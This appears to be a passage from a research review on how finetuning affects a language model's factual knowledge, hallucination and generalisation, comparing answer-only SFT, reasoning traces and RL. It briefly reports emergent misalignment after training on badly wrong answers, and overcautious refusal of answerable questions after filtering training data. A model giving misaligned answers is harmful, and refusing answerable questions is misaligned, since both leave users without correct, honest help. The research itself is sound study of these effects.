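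Qwen 2.5-1.5B was taught which real countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, its score on real places it had previously known fell by 39 points when the names were plausible and by about 4 when they were codes. If the model had forgotten real places because it ran out of capacity, the codes should have done about as much damage as the plausible names.

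With 10,000 invented places, the loss was larger the more closely the names resembled real cities in the original model's internal representations. It was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 points for names with some pieces replaced by code, and 10.3 points for full names.

The explanation that Kaplan and colleagues propose treats the model's factual memory as a matrix. It takes a vector k for a subject, such as Milan, and gives a score to each possible answer, such as Italy. A training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by

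$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar{u})\big)\,\big(k_j \cdot k_h\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, u<sub>y</sub> and u<sub>a</sub> are the output vectors of the two answers, and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece barely changes its answer for Milan. This simplified analysis predicts which facts will degrade most, but not by how much.

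The experiment doesn't fully rule out guessing. The codes could do little harm because the model learns to guess only when a name looks like a place. Checking whether the wrong answers match the countries of the most similar invented names would help settle this.

Dang and colleagues found that after training on unknown people, their model attended less to the person's name when answering, and so relied more on the rest of the question. This finding fits both accounts. An answer that ignores the name is in effect a blind guess for that type of question. When they added a penalty that kept the model's attention close to its original pattern, accuracy recovered substantially on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions.

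They also tested how the damage spreads by rewriting their reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. This may be why unknown facts inside worked reasoning hurt performance on plain factual questions more than on other reasoning tasks, which shared fewer words with the training text.

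Even when a model learns just one text, the new facts can appear in unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,320 short texts, one of which linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After 20 to 40 training steps that included this text, a model completed a sentence about the colour of polluted water with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". For each text, Sun and colleagues measured how much more likely the key word became in unrelated sentences on the same theme.

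The best predictor of leakage was the probability that the model assigned to the key word before training. Leakage was common when that probability was below about one in a thousand and slight when it was above. SFT produces the largest updates for words the model doesn't expect, and here those updates evidently affected much more than the sentence being learned. Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually, or discarding the largest weight updates, cut leakage by 50% to 95%, and the model still learned the text.

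### What happens when the training answer is false

Models can learn false statements. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country whose capital they changed. They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals. When given five sentence openings, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time.

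The finetuned models used the false facts much less than they repeated them. In a game, the model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight city cards. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. A model that had fully learned the false fact should also have used it in the game.

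Training on false answers also had much the same general side effects as training on true ones. One model trained on false capitals scored 4.4 points below its starting point on MMLU, but only 0.3 points below the control trained on true capitals.

Question-and-answer training gives a similar result. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports questions. On new questions, the model's answers were about as wrong as those in its training set. But when it had to choose between a true answer and a false one, it still gave the true one more probability. Training on the most badly wrong arithmetic answers also led the model to give misaligned answers to over 60% of unrelated questions, compared with 4% after training on mildly wrong ones.

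Whether a model internally represents a false fact as true depends on the text surrounding that fact in training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used training answers that gave false outcomes for 12 recent news events, then examined the model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. The model often still represented the true outcome as true when the answers merely asserted the false one, but the false outcome mostly replaced it when the answers described a consistent world in which the false outcome had happened.

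Both claims therefore have direct evidence, but from different kinds of data. The evidence that models learn false answers comes from heavy repetition or from training sets in which every answer is false. None of these experiments tests a few wrong answers among thousands of right ones. Since models fit unfamiliar answers slowly, they might need many passes to learn a stray error. The evidence on guessing comes from ordinary training sets of true answers, the usual case in answer-only finetuning.

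### How well the remedies work

| Remedy | Without it | With it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the best development score (Gekhman and colleagues) | 38.8% of test questions right | 43.0% | The model learns few of the new facts |
| "I don't know" labels on Unknown examples, 50 passes (Gekhman and colleagues) | 61% of test questions wrong | 21% | Right answers fall from 39% to 34% of all questions |
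| Updating only the attention layers (Kaplan and colleagues) | 78.0% on facts known before | 93.1% | The model learns 1% of the new facts |
| Self-distillation (Kaplan and colleagues) | 78.0% on facts known before | 90.8% | Almost none: it learns 93.4% of the new facts, against 94.6% |
| Removing unknown claims from longer answers (Becker and colleagues) | 36.0% of claims in biographies supported | 56.2% | Refusals rise from 4 to 252 out of 500 |

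Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but it works less well when a dataset mixes many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

Abstention labels reduce wrong answers the most, and they also remove the need to stop training at the right moment. The model correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it attempted, both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes over the training data. But it declined to answer over 40% of the questions, including some it would have got right.

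Filtering out unknown examples prevents the decline from long training, as the deletion test showed, but a strict filter can itself lower accuracy. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from about 16% to below 5%. PaLM also scored lower when trained on HighlyKnown questions alone. A filter should probably remove only the examples the model doesn't know at all.

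Self-distillation is the best choice when the model needs to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, which taught it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained on the full dataset, with a penalty for moving the model's predicted probabilities away from the copy's. In a run on 15,000 general instruction examples, the model's score on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, against 7.4 with ordinary finetuning. The test had only 229 questions, so these figures are rough.

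Training on known facts last also helps. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first, then on a small set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random helped much less.

Longer answers are harder to filter because one answer can combine known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a set of 3,468 real instruction examples into single claims and tested the original model on each. They then had another model rewrite the answers without the claims the original model couldn't recall. As the table shows, the model finetuned on the rewritten answers wrote more accurate biographies, largely because it declined to write about obscure people. It also became too cautious. On one test that mixes ordinary questions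 with questions about things that don't exist, 37% of its refusals were for questions that had answers.

Becker and colleagues also kept the number of refusals in the training set at 302 and varied only the share of known claims in the other answers. Models trained with 0% and 50% known claims wrote biographies of about the same accuracy, with 39.1% and 39.5% of claims supported. At 100%, the supported share rose to 51.8%, and refusals rose from 13 to 214. The earlier result with randomly placed "I don't know" labels suggests why. If some unfamiliar questions get a refusal and others a confident answer, unfamiliarity is a poor guide to when to refuse. The model can learn to refuse unfamiliar questions only once those confident answers are removed.

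## Do reasoning traces teach a model new facts, or help it recall old ones?

The *ReAct* paper grouped reasoning traces with bare answers, as training data that mostly makes a model memorise facts. But the two had different effects when Ma and Hewitt (2026) tried both on the same trivia questions in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. Finetuning on answers alone cut the share of questions the model got right by more than half, while finetuning on reasoning traces raised it slightly.

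### One model, trained three ways

Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that normally reasons before it answers, to answer TriviaQA questions closed-book. For answer-only SFT, the training text gave the correct answer, with a filler phrase such as "Need answer: New Zealand" in place of the reasoning. For SFT on reasoning traces, they had the original model reason about the training questions and kept 40,000 traces that ended in a correct answer. In RL, the model made eight attempts at each question. An exact match earned 1 point, an answer that merely contained the reference answer earned 0.5, and a badly formatted one lost 0.1. The reward did not depend on the reasoning.

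| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, reasoning switched off | 45.2 | 24.6 | – | – |
| Original, with reasoning | 60.1 | 30.7 | 25.5 | 3.5 |
| After answer-only SFT | 25.2 to 26.3 | – | – | – |
| After SFT on its own traces | 63.8 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 4.0 |
| After RL | 70.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 4.1 |

The scores are the percentage of test questions for which the model's answer contained the reference answer. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the other columns measure transfer. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. RL raised the score by 9.9 points on TriviaQA but by only 4.2, 2.1 and 0.6 points in the other columns, and the 0.6-point gain could be chance. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%.

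Neither successful method gave the model much chance to learn new facts. The traces came from the model itself, and the filter kept only those whose answer the model had already found. RL uses the reference answer only to score the model's attempts, so a fact that appears in none of the eight attempts gets no reward. Either method could reinforce a lucky guess, but most of the gain probably comes from better use of facts already in the weights.

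*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) argues that this experiment doesn't separate the effect of better access to knowledge from the effect of exposure to trivia data. In its own test, a model was trained with RL on rare facts, then tested on common facts involving different relations. After training, the model could state common facts that it had previously failed to produce, which exposure to the training data can't explain.

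The answer-only result is harder to interpret. Losing the habit of reasoning would explain a fall from 60% to 45%, the original model's score with reasoning off. The other 19 points must come from the training or the format. The model may have learned to guess on unfamiliar questions, but in the 2024 study of unknown facts, PaLM 2-S lost only about 4 points over 50 passes, and these runs lasted one to five passes. The filler may also have contributed, because it put the model into a format unlike its normal output. The scoring also differed slightly. For the other versions, a second model first extracted a single answer from each response, which the answer-only model's short outputs didn't need. This difference is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 30 points.

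Exact-match scores overstate what RL achieved. On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%, nearly three times the gain in recall. Since the reward was twice as large for an exact match as for a longer answer containing the right words, much of this gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

The reasoning did not become noticeably better either. The average trace on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt found that the trained model often just reached the right answer sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model suggested Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. RL can also improve recall when the model writes no reasoning trace. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied RL to models that had to give a short answer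 directly, and attributes the improvement to better factual recall.

### Why reasoning helps with a one-step fact

Reasoning is obviously useful when a question combines several facts. It is less clear why it should help with a single fact, such as the name of the tenth king of Nepal, which a model either remembers or doesn't. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied single-fact questions in three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. The weights, and therefore the stored facts, were the same in both conditions.

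They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. The advantage of reasoning often grew with the number of attempts, and in one case reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions with a correct answer. If reasoning only made a model choose its likely answers more reliably, that advantage should have shrunk. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, though only about 100 questions had that label.

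One explanation is that a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so any text it writes before the answer adds computation, whatever the words are. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing each trace with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from templates. A single "Let me think." helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain.

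On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens but was smaller at about 4,000. In a later comparison on the same two datasets, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9%, which suggests that extra computation accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. Over many attempts, however, no amount of filler matched real reasoning.

The rest of the benefit seems to come from the facts in the trace. When asked about Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to retrieve. To test this, they extracted the facts from each trace, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did much better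 with these facts than with filler of the same length, and they recovered most of the benefit of reasoning over many attempts. For example, the model named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler.

Priming depends on the model's own recall, which can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues gave the same model web search and had it check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

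Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. A line fitted to these comparisons had a slope of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference. The effect is therefore much smaller than it appears from the raw percentages. It may be smaller still, because some questions had as few as ten traces of each type, and noise in the rates for clean traces would lower the slope even if false facts had no effect.

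In a simulation, keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The same check could improve training data, because between a quarter and a third of the traces with a false fact still ended in the right answer. A filter that checks only answers, like Ma and Hewitt's, would keep those traces.

### Stored facts and absent ones

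If reasoning works by helping a model recall facts, it should help far more with facts that are in the weights than with facts that aren't. The two are hard to tell apart because a wrong answer looks the same in both cases. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of fact using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The passage didn't contain the answer, but it closely resembled what the model had probably read in pretraining. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on either task, without reasoning. They used a stricter test for whether the model knew the fact, which required it to answer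 each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. Two of the four asked about the fact in reverse. For example, one question asks where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of them, compared with 11% or 12% with reasoning. Among models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible, and at most 20% of those that didn't appear to be stored. Some of these last recoveries may have been educated guesses, or stored facts that the completion test missed.

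Reasoning helped most with facts that the models had more trouble recalling directly. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of facts from popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

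These results support the recall explanation, but the definitions bias them somewhat towards it. A fact needs to pass only one test to count as stored but four to count as known, so the definitions create some of the gap between the two. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which appears often in pretraining data. Smaller models lack many more of the facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of them, and even the version with 27 billion failed on 23%.

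The 2024 study of answer-only finetuning identified Unknown facts by testing the model without the original passage or any reasoning, so some of those facts may already have been in the weights. If so, training on their answers would have forced the model to produce directly what it could have reached by reasoning.

### When reasoning loses the right answer

Average scores don't show where reasoning makes answers worse. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared each Qwen3 model's direct answers to TriviaQA questions with its answers after reasoning.

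| Qwen3 model | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | Share of right direct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 22% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 10% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions. Reasoning helped on balance at every model size, but with it even the largest model got wrong one in ten of the questions it would have answered correctly without reasoning. One model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered Australia without reasoning, but with reasoning it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Traces that turned a right answer into a wrong one often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of the changes in both directions must be noise,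 because the models choose their words partly at random, so even two direct answers to the same question would sometimes differ.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by changing what RL compares. Ordinary RL of this kind scores each attempt against the average of the other attempts at the same question. If all of them use reasoning, nothing tells the model that a direct answer would have done better. Their method mixes six attempts with reasoning and two without. Before rescaling, the training signal for an attempt with reasoning is

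$$R - \mu_{\text{mix}} = (R - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

where R is its reward, μ<sub>T</sub> and μ<sub>N</sub> are the average rewards with and without reasoning, and α is the share of attempts that use reasoning, here 0.75. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model is right half the time with reasoning and 90% of the time without. Then μ<sub>T</sub> is 0 and μ<sub>N</sub> is 0.8, so a correct trace gets a signal of 0.8 instead of 1, and an incorrect one gets −1.2 instead of −1. Reasoning becomes less attractive on that question.

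Average accuracy over six sets of factual questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for the 4B model and from 27.6% to 29.6% for the 8B model. The same RL added at most 0.5 points when it used only attempts with reasoning, far less than the 9.9 points it added for GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA in Ma and Hewitt's study. Training set size may explain part of the difference, since the 4B model's run appears to have used about 5,700 questions and Ma and Hewitt used nearly 40,000. Either way, a gain as large as theirs may not be typical of RL on factual questions.

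### Do models trained to reason hallucinate more?

Most reasoning models learn to reason on mathematics and code, and it is unclear how this affects their factual accuracy. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that such training made models much less truthful. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depended on how the model was trained. The two studies disagree even about the same pair of models, DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1.

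| Test | What the model must do | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (Yao, Liu and colleagues) | Answer hard factual questions | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA (Yao, Liu and colleagues) | Answer trivia questions | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Avoid repeating common falsehoods | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HaluEval-QA (Li and Ng) | Pick the true answer from two | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Answer Chinese questions truthfully | 59.1 | 51.1 |

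Higher scores are better throughout. R1 does better than V3 at retrieving facts and worse at resisting or identifying false ones, so both studies can be right. Li and Ng read 200 of the HaluEval-QA questions that only V3 got right and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. They blame rewards that depend only on the final answer, because these don't penalise false statements in the reasoning when the answer is correct.

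Some of their other figures are too low to measure factual knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finetuned on R1's traces scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between the two answers would give about 50%. On most questions, it must have chosen the false answer or given no usable verdict.

Li and Ng's remedy checks each sentence of the reasoning against evidence. If a sentence contradicts the evidence but the overall attempt did well, training makes the model less likely to produce that sentence, instead of more likely. After RL with this change on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA.

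In tests by Yao, Liu and colleagues, all four models trained with SFT on reasoning and then RL improved on both sets of factual questions. Most models trained with RL alone got worse, one of them falling from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. All five models finetuned only on a stronger model's traces lost between 0.4 and 9.6 points of average accuracy. Some of the errors had little to do with facts. In one of these five models, 17.9% of the wrong TriviaQA answers came from traces that kept repeating the same flawed thought, about three times the rate in a model trained with both SFT and RL.

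These were finished models from different companies, so their data, rewards and training lengths all varied. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that these differences prevent such comparisons from isolating the effect of reasoning. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the effect of the full SFT-and-RL recipe as unresolved, but finds more agreement that RL makes models less likely to decline a question.

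### Learning from a stronger model's traces

The models finetuned only on a teacher's traces got worse, while GPT-OSS-20B improved slightly when finetuned on its own traces. One difference is that a model's own traces contain only statements it could already produce, so training on them requires little new knowledge. A teacher's traces may state facts the student has never stored, and training on these could teach it to guess, as training on unfamiliar answers without traces does.

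Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, tested teacher traces directly on factual questions. They collected about 3,400 traces with correct answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and finetuned eight smaller models on them. They also made about 3,900 "grounded" traces by giving the teachers the relevant chain of facts from Wikidata before they reasoned. The training questions came from ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset of questions that combine several facts.

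| Student and test | Before | Plain traces | Grounded traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ComplexWebQuestions | 13.5 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, SimpleQA | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WebQSP | 17.3 | 28.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ComplexWebQuestions | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleQA | 8.7 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, WebQSP | 62.1 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

On a single attempt, the smallest student improved on most tests. The largest improved on new questions from the training dataset but got worse on WebQSP, a set of simpler web questions. Part of the small model's gain probably came from getting into the habit of thinking step by step, because prompting it to do so without finetuning raised its WebQSP score from 17.3% to 23.4%.

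Across the four students with 3 to 32 billion parameters and all six tests, plain traces scored higher than grounded ones in 17 of 24 comparisons, including all four on SimpleQA. This suggests that false facts in the traces weren't the main problem. The grounded traces may have contained more facts that the student didn't know, because the teacher got them from a database. Zhang and colleagues didn't sort the facts by what each student knew, so this is a guess.

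Grounded traces did help when the 32-billion-parameter model had 16 attempts at each question, as it found at least one correct answer 6 to 14 points more often than before finetuning. Using that gain would require a way to pick out the correct attempt. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a similar pattern in student models that got worse after learning from a teacher model. On factual questions, the right answer still tended to appear among 16 attempts but was no longer the most common one. The study attributes this to the student picking up the teacher's overconfidence.

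A more controlled experiment shows that a student can learn new facts from a teacher's text, but hardly at all from feedback on its own. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used a teacher that knew entries in number tables that the student, Qwen3-4B, did not. Training either moved the student towards the teacher's demonstrations or had the student write its own attempts and corrected them with the teacher's probabilities. The two methods minimise different measures of the distance between the teacher's probabilities T and the student's S over the possible next tokens v:

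$$\text{forward} = \sum_v T(v)\ln\frac{T(v)}{S(v)} \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v S(v)\ln\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}$$

The forward version weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it strongly penalises a student for giving the correct token a low probability. The reverse version, used on the student's own attempts, weights each token by the student's probability, so tokens the student rarely writes count for little. If there are only two candidate digits, and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.98 while the student gives it 0.01, the usual gradient formulas show that the forward version pushes up the correct digit's score about eleven times as strongly as the reverse version.

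The results fit this. After training on its own attempts, the student followed the step-by-step format perfectly but got most of the table entries wrong, in one case giving 0135 instead of 8135. After training on the demonstrations, it gave the right entries. For procedures, training on its own attempts was enough. One student had learned from demonstrations by a teacher that couldn't handle branching calculations. It recalled every fact correctly but did the steps in the wrong order. Training on its own attempts, with corrections from a teacher that could handle branching calculations, fixed the order.

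## Do reasoning traces teach general rules when no outside facts are needed?

The student models in the number-table experiment could get the steps right and the facts wrong, or the reverse. With most factual questions, we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the model lacked a fact or reasoned badly. Puzzles avoid this problem because they include all the facts needed to solve them.

### Changing the rules after training

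Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that uses each card's value once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions along city streets. It was trained to answer with compass directions, such as northeast, and tested on relative ones, such as slightly left. The prompt always stated the current rule.

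Each model began with some SFT and then received either RL or more SFT on expert answers, with the same amount of compute. In RL, a program checked each attempt and the model could revise it. The table gives the percentage of card games solved, or of single navigation steps that were correct, under the new rules.

| Task | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
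| Card game, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised scores and SFT lowered them in all four versions. The same happened when only the look of the cards changed. After training on black suits, RL raised the score on red ones from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. But RL's gains under the new card values were small, and the model still failed on about 85% of hands. RL also needed the SFT stage, because without it the model wrote long, unstructured responses and never improved.

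The tests let the models revise their answers, which only the RL models had practised. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the program's feedback. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than the data.

"Memorises" is a plausible description of what the model does in the card game. Ignoring suits and order, there are only 1,820 possible hands, and the full training set has 800,000 examples, so a model could store a solution for every hand. The word is a less natural description of the navigation result, because after the extra SFT the model stopped doing something it could already do. It got four steps out of five right under the new rule before that training, and almost none afterwards.

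### Did the models ignore the new rule?

If the instructions are identical in every training example, a model can lower its loss without using them. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this explains the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers alone, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

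In Sokoban, the models learned to answer up, down, left or right. When the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4, they solved no puzzles. Lin and colleagues then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. The two models solved 93% and 90% of the puzzles, so they could still play but were answering with the old names.

Giving the four moves random names in each training example let answer-only models solve 84% to 92% of puzzles that used unfamiliar names. The training examples still contained no reasoning, and the loss was the same as before, so the earlier failure came from the data.

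Chu and colleagues' card-game test changes the meaning of the face cards and the size of the numbers at once. Lin and colleagues tested each change separately. The table shows the percentage of hands that Qwen2.5-7B solved.

| Training | Face cards worth 10, as in training | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, with varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
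| SFT on reasoning traces | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, with varied rules | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL after a little SFT on traces | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Training on varied rules taught the model to read what a face card was worth, but almost never helped it work with numbers above 10. Training on reasoning traces solved both problems. Llama's results were similar. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, it solved 0% of hands after SFT on answers, 86% after SFT on traces and 76% after RL.

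The comparison with RL is confounded because the traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with RL on the same tasks, so the SFT model was learning from the results of RL. Lin and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint for each method by its average score on these same tests, which favours methods whose scores rise and then collapse. Neither problem could produce a gap as wide as 6% against 86%, so the model clearly learned more of the game from traces than from answers.

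### Can answers alone teach a rule?

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann is a knight because her statement is true.

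Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, finetuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, usually 1,000 at a time. They used either answers alone or reasoning steps written by a program. Then they altered the training puzzles slightly, for example by replacing one person's statement so that the solution changed, and asked again. Their memorisation score is

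$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

A model that solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.5. Scores on eight-person training puzzles were around 0.5, so the models had memorised a large share of them. The models also got almost everything wrong when the prompt said that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

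The same models nevertheless got better at new puzzles, even when they had trained on answers alone. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones, up from near zero. A random guess has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes too. Memorisation and transfer increased together, and models trained on answers alone did not have consistently higher memorisation scores than models trained on reasoning steps.

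Reasoning traces still worked better for GPT-4o-mini with 10,000 examples, except on two-person puzzles, where the model sometimes got stuck in a loop. Llama 3 8B struggled to learn from traces with 1,000 examples or fewer. Together with the card game results, this suggests that answers can teach a rule if there are enough of them and the test resembles the training puzzles. Traces help more when the test differs from the training puzzles.

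The answer-only gains are harder to interpret because Llama also improved when every training answer misidentified at least one person. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the people the answers identified correctly. But they chose the number of errors at random between one and everyone, so on average more than half of the identities were wrong. Llama may have learned mostly how to lay out an answer. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from five-person training sets in which every answer was wrong but improved when no more than half the answers were wrong, so its gains probably reflect learning the rule.

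### Whose solutions, and how many?

Most comparisons give RL more data than SFT. In RL, the model may try each question eight times, while in SFT it usually sees one correct solution per question. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 sets of questions from other fields, such as science, planning and flight booking. The SFT solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL.

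| Training on mathematics | Average score on the 12 other tests |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL, eight attempts per question | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per question, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per question, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, one solution per question, 70% from the RL-trained model | 40.1 |
| SFT, about eight solutions per question, from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 |
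| SFT, about eight solutions per question, from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, about eight solutions per question, 90% from the RL-trained model | 44.4 |

The source of the solutions mattered most. With eight solutions per question, training on those from the RL-trained model gave a score 7.0 points higher than training on those from Qwen3-14B. Going from one solution to eight added 5.0 points with the RL-trained model's solutions but only 1.8 with Qwen3-14B's. Hou and colleagues think this is because solutions are easier to learn from when they come from a model close to the one being trained. Mixing in a few solutions from the other source added up to 1.4 points.

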